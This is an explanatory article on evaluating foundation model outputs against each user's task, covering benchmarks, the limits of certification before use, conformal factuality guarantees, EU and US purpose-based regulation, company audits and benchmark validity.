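# Evaluating foundation model outputs in the context of each user's task

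## Evaluating a model, a workflow and a single output

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks its makers did not specify in advance. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the best-known kind. The same model can draft a letter, fix a program, answer a chemistry question and summarize a long document. Evaluating an output means judging whether it is good enough for some purpose. This is unusually hard with foundation models because the purpose is the user's, and the user often has not stated it.

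Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), a large group at Stanford University, coined the term "foundation model" and explained the choice in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it hid the fact that these models are unfinished, a base on which other people build systems for particular tasks. The term "general-purpose" survived in policy writing. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "general-purpose AI" to mean nearly the same thing, including image generators and models that predict the structure of proteins.

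A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed scoring rule, so different models' scores can be compared. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has analysed the results of 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks. One of them, GPQA-Diamond, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Benchmarks are much older than language models. Early speech recognition researchers received theirs as tapes in the post. The reasoning is still that a system that does well on examples that were not in its training data will probably do well on similar examples in use.

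Context is harder to define. In the glossary to a pilot evaluation, NIST (2025) uses a definition from an international usability standard that covers users, goals, tasks, resources and the technical, social and organisational environment. Judging an output requires only the facts about the user, the purpose and the setting that change which output is good. The pilot's first test prompt is a request for instructions on making hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. Later prompts repeat the request for a vegetarian, for eight people, for under 50 dollars, for someone with a nut allergy and for someone with coeliac disease. The first prompt is an underspecified request, one that omits information needed to tell a good answer from a bad one. A recipe with ordinary wheat buns answers it well but would make the person with coeliac disease ill, and that person might well have typed only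 the first prompt.

### One patient history, two readers

*Contextual Evaluation of AI*, a working paper by the Harvard computer scientists Doshi-Velez and Glassman, gives a parallel medical example with higher stakes. Two clinicians each want a summary of the same patient's history. One is looking for chronic conditions, while the other is considering a new drug and is worried about its side effects.

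Suppose the model gives both clinicians the same summary. It lists the patient's diabetes and high blood pressure, with dates and current treatment, but omits a severe rash that followed a course of antibiotics eleven years ago. The first clinician has what she needed, but the second may harm the patient. He can't tell from the summary that anything is missing, since every sentence in it is true.

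A summary is meant to leave things out, and one that kept every old complaint would be of little use to the first clinician. Whether the model dropped the right things depends on who is reading and why, so the missing rash isn't a malfunction in any simple sense. Doshi-Velez and Glassman also note that omissions are harder for a reader to deal with than irrelevant sentences, which are annoying but can be skipped, because the reader cannot react to a fact that never appeared.

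### Three things to evaluate

Someone who asks whether the AI in this story is any good could be asking about the model, how the hospital uses it, or the summary on the screen. These are separate questions, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

Evaluating a model means asking whether it is generally capable. Developers do this to find out whether a new version improves on the last, and buyers do it to draw up a shortlist. Benchmarks suit both purposes. *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study of how people in research, product and policy work use benchmarks, found that they were comfortable using them to compare models with one another. They still did further assessments of their own, because benchmarks tested something different from what they meant to do with the model. In announcing its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST accepts that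 such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" and recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

A workflow is the model together with the instructions, the documents it may consult, the software, and the staff who act on the result. Evaluating a workflow means testing whether all of this together does the organisation's job. A hospital department might collect old patient histories, have its senior clinicians write down what a good summary of each would contain, and check how often the system's summaries meet that standard. Bommasani and colleagues made an early version of this distinction when they separated "intrinsic" evaluation of a foundation model from "extrinsic" evaluation of the task-specific systems built on it. They noted a complication that still misleads buyers. An extrinsic result depends on both the model and how someone adapted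 it, so a poor score may be due to the instructions and a good one may owe little to the model.

Testing the model or the workflow does not settle whether this clinician can rely on this summary now. Suppose the department has found that 97 of every 100 summaries are sound. That figure may be all the clinician needs for a low-stakes purpose, but it doesn't identify the three bad summaries. It also may not hold for both readers if the senior clinicians had chronic conditions in mind when they decided what "sound" meant.

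Good results for a model, a workflow or a single output may carry over only loosely to the others. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system turns out to be. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the NIST centre that tests leading AI models, Keller, Steed and Bergman list how well such tests predict this among the field's open questions.

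The NIST pilot tested chatbot applications with a fixed set of prompts, with people who tried to break them, and with people who used them in realistic settings. It scored the risk that the output would not meet the needs of its intended use, with ten as the worst score. One meal-planning application scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts and 2.80 in realistic use. Another application, which was supposed to discuss television series without giving away the plot, scored 2.29 on the fixed prompts and 4.29 in realistic use. If realistic use is the standard, the fixed-prompt scores overstated the risk for the first application and understated it for the second. These are example results from a pilot, on different applications, so the sizes of the differences deserve little weight.

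### What "contextual" means

The word "contextual" is used for evaluations of two of the three objects, and the two uses are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) contrasts "frontier evals", which measure how well a model performs in different domains, with "contextual evals", which measure performance within a specific product or internal workflow. Contextual evals in this sense evaluate a workflow in the context of a company. OpenAI's example is a system that turns promising sales emails into booked product demonstrations while keeping to the company's style. A small team of technical staff and sales experts defines success, assembles ideal answers and tests the system against them.

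Doshi-Velez and Glassman use "contextual evaluation" for the judgement a user makes at task time, when the user has an output and must decide whether to rely on it. The context is one person's task. They say users do this checking "not for the system designer but for themselves". In OpenAI's version, users' reactions after launch should also feed back into the test, but as evidence about the system for the people who run it.

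The NIST pilot uses a variant, "contextual robustness", to mean a system's ability to maintain its performance across varied circumstances and user expectations, which makes it a property of an application. Doshi-Velez also co-authored an earlier proposal for another variant, "contextualized evaluation", with Liao, Zhang and others in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*. It dealt with explainable AI, the study of methods that show people why a system produced a given result, and started from the observation that an engineer looking for a fault and a professional making a decision use explanations for different purposes. The idea that quality depends on use was therefore around before it was applied to chatbots. The later paper added the claim about who has to judge quality, and when.

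### The 2024 proposal

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave NIST several assignments, and NIST asked the public for information to help carry them out. Doshi-Velez and Glassman (2024) replied on 2 February 2024 with *Comment of Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena L. Glassman* and attached the working paper as an exhibit.

They argue that nobody can certify a foundation model in advance as, say, a good summariser, for two reasons. The range of possible inputs and outputs is too large for any test set to cover. And on many tasks, the user's own goals, values and preferences determine much of what counts as correct, so two people can look at the same input and output and reasonably disagree. Where personal context dominates, they say the "gold standard" should be evaluation by users at task time, with as much protection from harm as designers can provide.

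The comment also supports benchmarks. It considers tests before release useful for flagging problems, and its first recommendation is an open platform where marginalised communities could build benchmarks for their own languages and cultures. The second recommendation, on task time, is that NIST work out requirements for particular uses, such as links to sources when a model answers questions or a quick way to see what a summary left out. NIST's more recent drafts have mostly dealt with evaluating models and workflows. Examples are the guidance on benchmarks and *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method that an organisation can use to design an assessment around its own goals.

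The proposal also differs from a more similar method, the user study in which researchers assign participants their tasks. In one session of the NIST pilot's field tests, the instructions told people to suppose that they wanted to plan a meal around their dietary restrictions or preferences, and a questionnaire afterwards asked how likely they were to cook it. Someone actually cooking around an allergy has a kitchen, a budget and guests, and finds out while reading the recipe which of these matter, but a participant who is only imagining the task may never find out. NIST partly allowed for this by giving its testers "free play" sessions on a topic of their own choice, though they were still exploring at a researcher's invitation and perhaps had little at stake. Doshi-Velez and Glassman compare their approach to contextual inquiry, a design method in which researchers observe people doing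 their own work because this reveals needs that nobody thought to ask about.

The working paper argues from examples and reports no experiment. It also does not separate two claims that deserve different degrees of confidence. The first is that only the user can say whether an output serves the user's purpose. The patient history example makes this hard to deny, at least where the user has not stated that purpose. The second is that users with suitable tools will judge well. This claim needs testing, since a tired clinician at the end of a shift is not obviously a better judge than a careful test team.

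Evidence from users is also hard to gather and combine. Schwartz and Waters (2026) agree that model-centred metrics hide differences between users, workflows and settings, but they find the user-centred studies that might replace these metrics small, fragmented and only loosely connected to the causes of model behaviour.

The claim has since grown to cover more tasks. The working paper dealt with summaries and lists of ideas. The announcement for Glassman's April 2025 talk at MIT, MIT LIDS's *AI4 Society Seminar* (2025), also listed searching, sensemaking, and reading and writing text or code. A machine can check parts of some of these tasks, for example by running a program's tests, so the argument probably applies to them unevenly.

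### Spam warnings and spelling suggestions

Software has long left some final decisions to the user, and Doshi-Velez and Glassman give familiar examples. An email service sends some messages straight to the spam folder but only tags others as suspicious, and the recipient decides what to do with them. A spelling checker underlines a word and suggests another, but doesn't make the change, because the unusual word may be a surname or a joke. Search engines run the search on the corrected spelling without asking, but they display the correction and offer the original query one click away. In each case the system makes a suggestion, or acts in a way that is easy to see and undo. The user has the final say, so nobody had to certify that the spelling checker would be right about every possible sentence.

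The precedents are better evidence for that division of labour than for how much effort it takes. A writer who sees a red line under a word already knows what she meant, so the check takes a second. The clinician with the summary does not know what the full record contains, and reading it to check would defeat the purpose of the summary. A spelling checker also marks possible errors, whereas nothing in a fluent summary shows that the rash is missing. Doshi-Velez and Glassman accept in their comment that checking at task time has to be easy enough, most of the time, for people to do it. This explains the interest in interfaces that help people notice and judge the choices an AI has made. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) treats noticing and judging those choices as a condition of recovering from the bad ones.

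## What can be certified before anyone uses the system

Checking outputs one by one takes effort, so anyone responsible for an AI system would rather settle as much as possible beforehand. Advance certification means declaring, before a system is used, that its outputs will be good enough for a stated range of uses. Doshi-Velez and Glassman argue that this is impossible for a foundation model that summarises whatever people give it. Their argument rests on two premises of unequal strength, one about the number of possible requests and answers and the other about users' differing goals.

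They conclude that tests before release "can only be used to flag problems". If a model does badly on a few patients' notes before release, a hospital should doubt that it will do well on the wards, but good results on those notes are not enough for it to be confident that the model will.

Some AI systems can be evaluated before anyone uses them. Engineers who bring a handwritten-digit reader to a new country can test it on digits collected there. They can also describe the images it is likely to receive, flag those that don't fit, and check whether it relies on sensible features. Older systems for summarising news came with large sets of articles and human-written bullet points, so a good score on held-out articles was decent evidence of how they would perform on similar ones. People give foundation models court files, course feedback, meeting transcripts and clinical notes to summarise,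 mostly without reference summaries to compare the results against, and the models are too large for anyone to determine which features they rely on overall.

### How far clean tests reach

A hospital can put an upper limit on a system's failure rate by testing it on n requests drawn at random from those its staff actually make. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. When the system passes every test, the upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, the left side is close to −np, so the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures in 300 tests, the limit is about 1%, and with none in 3,000 it is about 0.1%.

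This calculation does not depend on the number of possible requests. For the same reason, an opinion poll of a thousand people works about as well for a large country as for a small one. So the premise about size, taken literally, is wrong as an objection to estimating an average failure rate. But the hospital needs a sample of the requests that the system will receive, and it has none before launch. Doshi-Velez and Glassman's wording allows this reading, since they complain that nobody can describe the documents "in a way that meaningfully would connect to generalization".

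The bound covers only requests like those tested. If 5% of real requests are of kinds that the tests left out, 3,000 tests without a failure limit the failure rate to 0.1% on the other 95% and place no limit on the rest. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, or about 5.1%. With only 300 tests, that figure would be about 6%, so running ten times as many tests lowers it by less than one percentage point, and more tests of the same kinds could never bring it below 5%.

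A model may handle some unfamiliar requests well. One that summarises heart patients' notes well will probably cope with kidney patients' notes, but this prediction rests on somebody's judgement that the two are alike, and the 3,000 results provide no evidence for that judgement. The 5% is also a guess until the hospital has a log of real requests, and staff may change what they ask for as they learn what the system can do.

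The number of kinds of request matters when each kind needs separate assurance. A hospital with 20 specialities, 10 types of document and 10 common purposes has 2,000 combinations. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% in each would take 300 tests without a failure per combination, or 600,000 in total, and someone able to recognise a bad summary would have to grade every one.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that the graders catch every failure. If the graders miss half of the failures, 300 clean results support an upper limit of 2% on the failure rate instead of 1%. If the 300 tests are 30 questions about each of 10 patients, and the system tends to get a patient's record entirely right or entirely wrong, they may provide little more evidence than 10 independent tests, which could all be clean even with a failure rate of 26%.

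Whether tests can only disprove a claim or also support it depends on the claim. One invented allergy disproves the claim that a system never invents allergies, but no number of clean tests can prove it. If the claim is that fewer than 1% of summaries contain an error on a stated stream of requests, clean results support it just as failures count against it. Even a failure isn't always a reason to reject a system. The meal planner in the NIST pilot looked riskier on fixed prompts than in realistic use, so a buyer who rejected it on the prompts alone might have made a mistake. How closely a test has to resemble the use is a question of validity, the degree to which evidence supports the particular claim drawn from a test result.

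### A ceiling that a better model does not raise

The premise about goals and preferences is harder to escape. Consider everyone who types the same request. Each purpose behind it has some share of these users, and any one output serves some purposes and not others. Adding up the shares of the purposes that an output serves gives the share of users it satisfies. The ceiling for a system that sees only the request is the largest total that any single output can reach:

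ceiling = max over outputs y of Σ P(g), summed over the purposes g that y serves

In a version of the earlier patient summary example with invented figures, 60% of the clinicians who ask for a summary are looking for chronic conditions and 40% are checking for possible reactions to a new drug. They all type the same words, and one page has room to serve only one purpose. The system can satisfy at most 60% of them, by always writing for the majority. A more capable model would write a better page for that 60% and still fail the others. A system that varied its output to match the split, writing for chronic conditions 60% of the time and for drug reactions 40% of the time, would satisfy only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%.

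A system can pass every test and still fail many of its users if the graders have a different task in mind. If the senior clinicians who graded the summaries were all thinking of chronic conditions, the hospital could collect 300 passes, announce a failure rate below 1%, and still send 40% of its clinicians a summary that doesn't serve them. More tests graded the same way would make the hospital more confident in that rate without correcting it.

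Each way of raising the ceiling has a drawback. A two-page summary that covers both purposes could satisfy everyone who reads both pages. If the drug reactions are on page two and a fifth of the clinicians who need them stop at page one, the summary satisfies 60% + 0.8 × 40%, or 92%, of clinicians, and every clinician has twice as much to read. Continuing to add material in this way would eventually reproduce the full record.

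Asking clinicians about their purpose could also raise the ceiling to 100%. If one clinician in ten ignores the question and gets the summary written for the majority, the figure is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 60%, or 96%. The question would interrupt everybody, including the 60% whom the original page would have served. The system might instead use information it already has, such as the ward. Suppose half the requests come from a ward where 90% of readers want chronic conditions and half from one where only 30% do. The overall shares are still 60% and 40%, but a system that chooses the summary by ward can satisfy 90% of readers in the first and 70% in the second, or 80% on average.

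How low the ceiling is in practice depends on how much users differ, which the working paper does not measure. It claims only that the user's values and goals "may define a significant portion" of what that user considers correct. For a request to convert a date to another format, the ceiling is close to 100%. Lists of ideas may also do better than the argument suggests. Doshi-Velez and Glassman observe that a cyclist, a parent of school-age children and a long-distance commuter will like different proposals for public works. A list of ten proposals can contain something for each of them, and a bad idea takes only a few seconds to read. But a summary that omits the rash is inadequate for a clinician who needs that fact, whatever else it includes.

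### Where certification works

Some properties of an output don't depend on who is reading. A program can check that a summary stays under 300 words or that every date in it is a real date. It can check every output before anyone sees it, so sampling is unnecessary. Designers can also guarantee some properties by construction. An extractive summary copies its sentences word for word from the source, so it cannot contain an invented sentence, although a poor selection may still mislead.

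Compliance with bans on content can also be certified in advance, but only in part. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that an amendment to the European Union's AI Act bans systems that generate material depicting child sexual abuse, or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Sexual images of children are unacceptable whatever the user's purpose. Consent is harder to check because it depends on the person in the picture, and neither the request nor the image necessarily reveals whether that person agreed.

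Passing random tests is also weak statistical evidence that a filter will stop people who want forbidden content, because they rephrase their requests until one works. A filter that lets through one attempt in 10,000 would pass 300 random tests almost every time, but someone who makes 10,000 varied attempts has about a 63% chance of getting past it, even without learning from the failures.

Certification also works for narrow, repeated uses. Doshi-Velez and Glassman concede that with enough testing and redesign, one could come to trust a system that summarises clinical notes for a particular hospital department. This follows from their own premises. A department's notes are much alike, so a sample of last month's notes is a fair guide to next month's, and if its readers all want the same thing, one system can serve them all well. Trust in the system should end when any of this changes, for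 instance when the department starts taking a new kind of patient or the supplier replaces the model.

### A guarantee on facts

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed a method that gives a formal guarantee about open-ended text. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns any model's rough confidence scores into statements that hold with a chosen probability. The idea is to delete the doubtful claims from an answer until what remains is entirely true with, say, 90% probability. It works like this:

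1. Collect a calibration set of requests like those the system will face, and have the model answer them.
2. Split each answer into separate claims. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 for this.
3. Give each claim a confidence score. Their best method generated five more answers to the same request and counted how many of them contained the claim.
4. Have people mark each claim true or false.
5. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off score at which every surviving claim is true. This lies just above the score of its most confident false claim.
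6. Sort these cut-offs from low to high. With n answers and a permitted error rate α, choose the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
7. For each new answer, delete the claims that score below the chosen cut-off and join the rest into readable text.

With 99 calibration answers and a 90% target, the chosen cut-off is the 90th smallest of the cut-offs those answers need. The proof assumes only that the new request and the calibration requests are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The cut-off that the new answer needs is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the others. In 90 of them, the chosen cut-off is high enough that every claim left after filtering is true. In general, with n calibration answers and a target of 1 − α, the probability that all remaining claims are true is at least 1 − α and, under mild conditions, at most 1 −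 α + 1/(n + 1). The guarantee holds even with a poor confidence score, but the filter then deletes more true claims along with the false ones.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on 50 requests from each of three datasets. When GPT-4 wrote short biographies, only about 25% of the answers were free of false or unverifiable claims. Filtering raised this share to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On questions that people had put to Google, filtering raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it raised the share by about the same amount and removed a tenth. Filtering can remove most of an answer's content. It cut a paragraph on the politics, party and historical writing of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore to his dates and the statement that he was a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia.

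This method provides a certificate before the user sees the answer, and the certificate covers text that nobody had seen in advance. It certifies truth but not usefulness. The annotators counted claims they labeled subjective as acceptable, so the method leaves out the user's preferences by design. An empty answer passes, and a summary that omits the rash could also satisfy the guarantee, since the filter can only delete text.

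### Omissions, reasoning and changed conditions

*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to address omissions. The user sets the share of important sentences that a summary must retain and how often it may fall short. A model scores each sentence of a document for importance, and calibration finds a cut-off low enough to meet both targets. The guarantee covers only extractive summaries, and a model that rewrites the selected sentences more smoothly may lose some of the content.

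They also recognise that a doctor and an administrator would want different things from the notes on a hospital stay. Each can mark the important sentences in a calibration set to get their own cut-off. The experiments used 100 labelled documents, and 50 gave comparable results. For the two clinicians, this approach would partly lift the ceiling, because the system would then have information about which kind of reader it was serving. The approach suits someone who reads such notes for the same purpose every week better than someone with a one-off question.

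Summaries with this guarantee are long. In transcripts of companies' earnings calls, experts had marked only 10% of the sentences as important. To keep at least 80% of those in at least 80% of the transcripts, the best scoring model could remove only 37% of all sentences. Asking a model directly to keep a given share of the important content produced much shorter summaries, but only 55% to 70% of them met the request. Even with the guarantee, a summary with a target of 80% could omit the rash. A clinician who can't accept that has to require all the important sentences and read a longer summary.

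Reasoning raises a different problem because a true step in a proof may be useless if the filter has deleted the step it depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires that the surviving claims support one another in order. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this version assumes someone knows the true logical dependencies between the claims, though in practice nobody may know them.

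All of these guarantees need calibration requests that resemble the real ones, so they may not hold for kinds of request missing from the calibration data. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the filter under such mismatches, on systems that answer from supplied documents. When they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered a different model's answers, the share of fully true answers could fall below the promised level, most clearly in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored the promised level, but the filter then returned many more empty answers.

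### Why an average is not a promise to this user

Even when every condition holds, the probability in a conformal guarantee is an average over requests rather than a probability for each individual request. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate this with a doctor who gives each patient a predicted range for the effect of a treatment. The ranges could be right for exactly 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, if those patients make up 5% of the clinic and the ranges are right for everyone else.

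Ideally, the 95% guarantee would hold for each patient, whatever their age, history and symptoms. Earlier work had proved that no method can do this without assumptions about the data, unless it gives ranges so wide that they are useless. Barber and colleagues showed that it is hardly easier to guarantee 95% within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. A method that does so must give ranges essentially no narrower than those of a method that aims for 99.5% overall, and those are very wide. This is because all the errors could fall in one group, and errors for 0.5% of all patients amount to 5% of a group that makes up a tenth of them.

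A workable compromise is to name the groups in advance. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, did this for biographies of 8,516 people on Wikipedia. Under Mohri and Hashimoto's method, reliability varied with how often people viewed the subject's page. Calibrating for the groups separately made reliability steady, but it meant deleting more from the biographies of obscure people. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also provides a separate guarantee for each group.

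Cherian and colleagues also returned part of the decision to the user. They asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine. A filter set to a 90% chance of no false claims deleted nearly all of the four-sentence answer. Their method instead picked a level that would keep most of the answer and reported it, in this case 63%. That figure is accurate, but someone still has to decide whether 63% is good enough for a question about a vaccine, and that depends on what they mean to do with the answer.

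Groups must also be defined by recorded information. A hospital can calibrate separately by ward, age or type of note, but it cannot do so for clinicians who are worried about drug reactions unless the software can identify them. A guarantee for each group therefore does not cover differences in purpose that nobody has stated.

### Laws that fix the purpose

For decades, regulators have approved complicated products largely by making the manufacturer say what the product is for. Under the EU AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Providers of high-risk systems must test them before sale against measures and thresholds set beforehand to suit that purpose. They must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such testing is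 feasible for an assistant that ranks applications for nursing jobs at a hospital, but hardly for one that helps with anything.

The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on how a system is used. *AI Act*, from PubAffairs Bruxelles, lists high-risk uses including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management. A general chatbot has none of these purposes when its developer releases it, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. A company that redirects a general system to one of the listed uses can take on the provider's duties.

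Most of this process is not yet in operation in December 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July. Legislators had settled on testing against a purpose before anyone had agreed in detail on how to do it. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to have technical standards and guidelines ready first.

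American medical device law already applies a similar, much older concept. A product's "intended use" is the objective intent of those legally responsible for its labelling, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer it from labels, advertising and other statements. Many manufacturers get clearance by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale with the same intended use. A major change in the intended use requires a new submission.

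Fixing the purpose weakens both of Doshi-Velez and Glassman's premises, since it reduces the requests that need testing and sets the goal for grading the answers. But the purpose is fixed only on paper, and people may still make the 5% of requests that are of untested kinds, even though these fall outside the approved use. Doctors are generally allowed to use a cleared device for purposes its label does not mention, and a text box accepts any question. The approval does not cover the answers to such requests, and the user may not notice.

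US law also relies on checking at task time in a limited way. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software. In effect, the user's check replaces advance approval. This would only partly work for the patient summary. Links from each sentence to the record would let the clinician verify what the summary contains, but no link would point to the rash, because the summary omits it.

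### Auditing the company instead

Another approach is to certify a company's conduct rather than its outputs. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post in December 2026, reports an agreement between the White House and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December, each company is to have its own staff and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models, and to announce a process for introducing internal controls, partly to ensure that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary, and no date is set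 for the auditors to finish.

An auditor of controls checks whether the company has a rule, whether staff follow it, and whether anyone acts when they don't. The evidence consists of written procedures, test logs, incident reports and interviews. All of it can exist before any customer uses the model, so the audit is possible however many requests users could make and however varied their purposes are. But this evidence doesn't show whether the outputs suit each user's task. A developer could follow all its procedures, test every release, record every incident and pass its audit, while 40% of the clinicians at some hospital received a summary written for somebody else's purpose.

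Auditors can assess harm less directly the further they are from the system's use. Pinacho-Davidson (2026), in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, distinguishes audits of a company's governance, of the model and of the application built on it. Governance auditors can assess harm only indirectly, through guidelines and procedures, because the eventual uses are still unknown. Tests can reveal how severe a fault in the model is, for example how easily someone can get the model to produce dangerous instructions. The risk from that fault depends on who uses the application and for what, and harm becomes observable, and often measurable, at the application level. Pinacho-Davidson therefore recommends concentrating on the application, which is also the only level many buyers can inspect, because they rent the model from a company that does not let them examine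 it.

An audit of controls is most useful to someone who already has a certificate for a narrow use and wants to know whether it is still valid. The hospital department that found no failures in 300 summaries tested one version of a model on one kind of note. An auditor can find out whether the supplier announces model changes, whether anyone at the hospital reruns the tests after a change, and who has the authority to switch the system off if it fails them.

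## What a benchmark score says about a particular task

A hospital that is choosing a model rarely has 300 graded summaries from its own wards. It usually has only published scores. Suppose model A scored 90% on a benchmark of medical licensing questions, and a clinician wants to know whether A will summarise patients' histories well enough for her to prescribe from them. Getting from the score to that conclusion takes four steps, each with its own assumption:

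1. A answered 90% of the questions correctly, so it has good medical knowledge. This assumes that the items measure the ability they are supposed to measure.
2. A has good medical knowledge, so it has the ability she needs. This assumes that medical knowledge is what matters in summarising a history.
3. A has the ability she needs, so it will do well on her requests. This assumes that her requests resemble the test items.
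4. A will do well on her requests, so its summaries will serve her. This assumes that her standard resembles the test's scoring rule.

All four assumptions are nearly true for some tasks. A programmer who wants short functions that pass a set of tests can rely on a high score from a benchmark that scores short functions by running tests, almost without further checks, while the clinician needs to check more.

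### What the items measure

Construct validity is how well a test score supports claims about the quality the test is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that cannot be observed directly, such as personality, and "reasoning" in a language model is another such quality.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, compared tests that all supposedly measure mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but only 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. It scored 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH and 59.1% on the science questions of GPQA. GPQA demands less reasoning than the easy olympiad problems but much more scientific knowledge, so a model can miss a question because it lacks a fact. A buyer therefore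 learns little from a score of "90% on reasoning" without knowing which questions the model answered.

A model may also have seen a benchmark's questions in training and memorized the answers, a problem known as contamination. Models did significantly worse on new questions that resembled GSM8K's, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes as a likely sign of contamination.

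### From the ability to the clinician's task

Whether the ability matters depends partly on ecological validity, which is how well a test reflects the setting where people will use the system. On the ward, the model has to find a few relevant entries in a long record, inside the hospital's software, for a reader in a hurry. Medical knowledge helps it recognise what is relevant, but a licensing exam contains no long record to search.

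External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test, including on other inputs. Patient records, for example, are often longer, less complete and less consistent than exam questions. Even a small difference in inputs can matter. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

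The scoring rule may also differ from the clinician's standard. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, point out that accuracy, the most familiar measure, treats false positives and false negatives alike. Such a rule penalizes inventing an allergy and missing one equally, though a clinician about to prescribe would probably worry more about missing one.

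The more the user's standard differs from the scoring rule's, the less the score can establish. Suppose her verdict would differ from the rule's on a share d of the outputs. If the rule passes 90% of them, she would accept between 90% − d and 90% + d, up to a maximum of 100%. If d is 10%, she would accept between 80% and 100%. If the test's makers had chronic conditions in mind and she is looking for drug reactions, d could be as high as 90%, and she could accept anywhere from none of the outputs to all of them.

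### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark makers support these assumptions. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search, a screening by a language model and a manual check narrowed these to 445 articles that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. Then 29 experts recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, what its tasks were, how it scored answers and what its makers concluded.

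Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the ability they tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the items came from whatever data was easy to get, and in another 27.0%, some did. Only 17.1% drew any items at random, which is necessary for using test results to put a limit on a failure rate. Exact matching against a stored answer was by far the most common scoring method, used in 81.3% of the benchmarks and used alone in 40.7%, while 13.0% used human ratings. Only about half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity.

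Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, which matters when choosing between models with close scores. If a benchmark has 200 independent questions, a score of 90% has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 86% to 94%. Another model that scores 88% may be just as good. Close scores are common among the best models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores had bunched together.

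The review's percentages are approximate, although it reports them with decimals. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that buyers now consult. A test can be good even if a justification is missing. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, although its makers published no analysis of the errors. They are more doubtful about using it to test logical reasoning.

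A clinician can check much of this herself by reading a couple of dozen items along with their scored answers. That would still leave her judging the test, whereas contextual evaluation means judging the output she intends to use. The two differ in most practical respects:

| | Benchmark testing | Contextual evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | A model, over a fixed set of items | An output, for one person's task |
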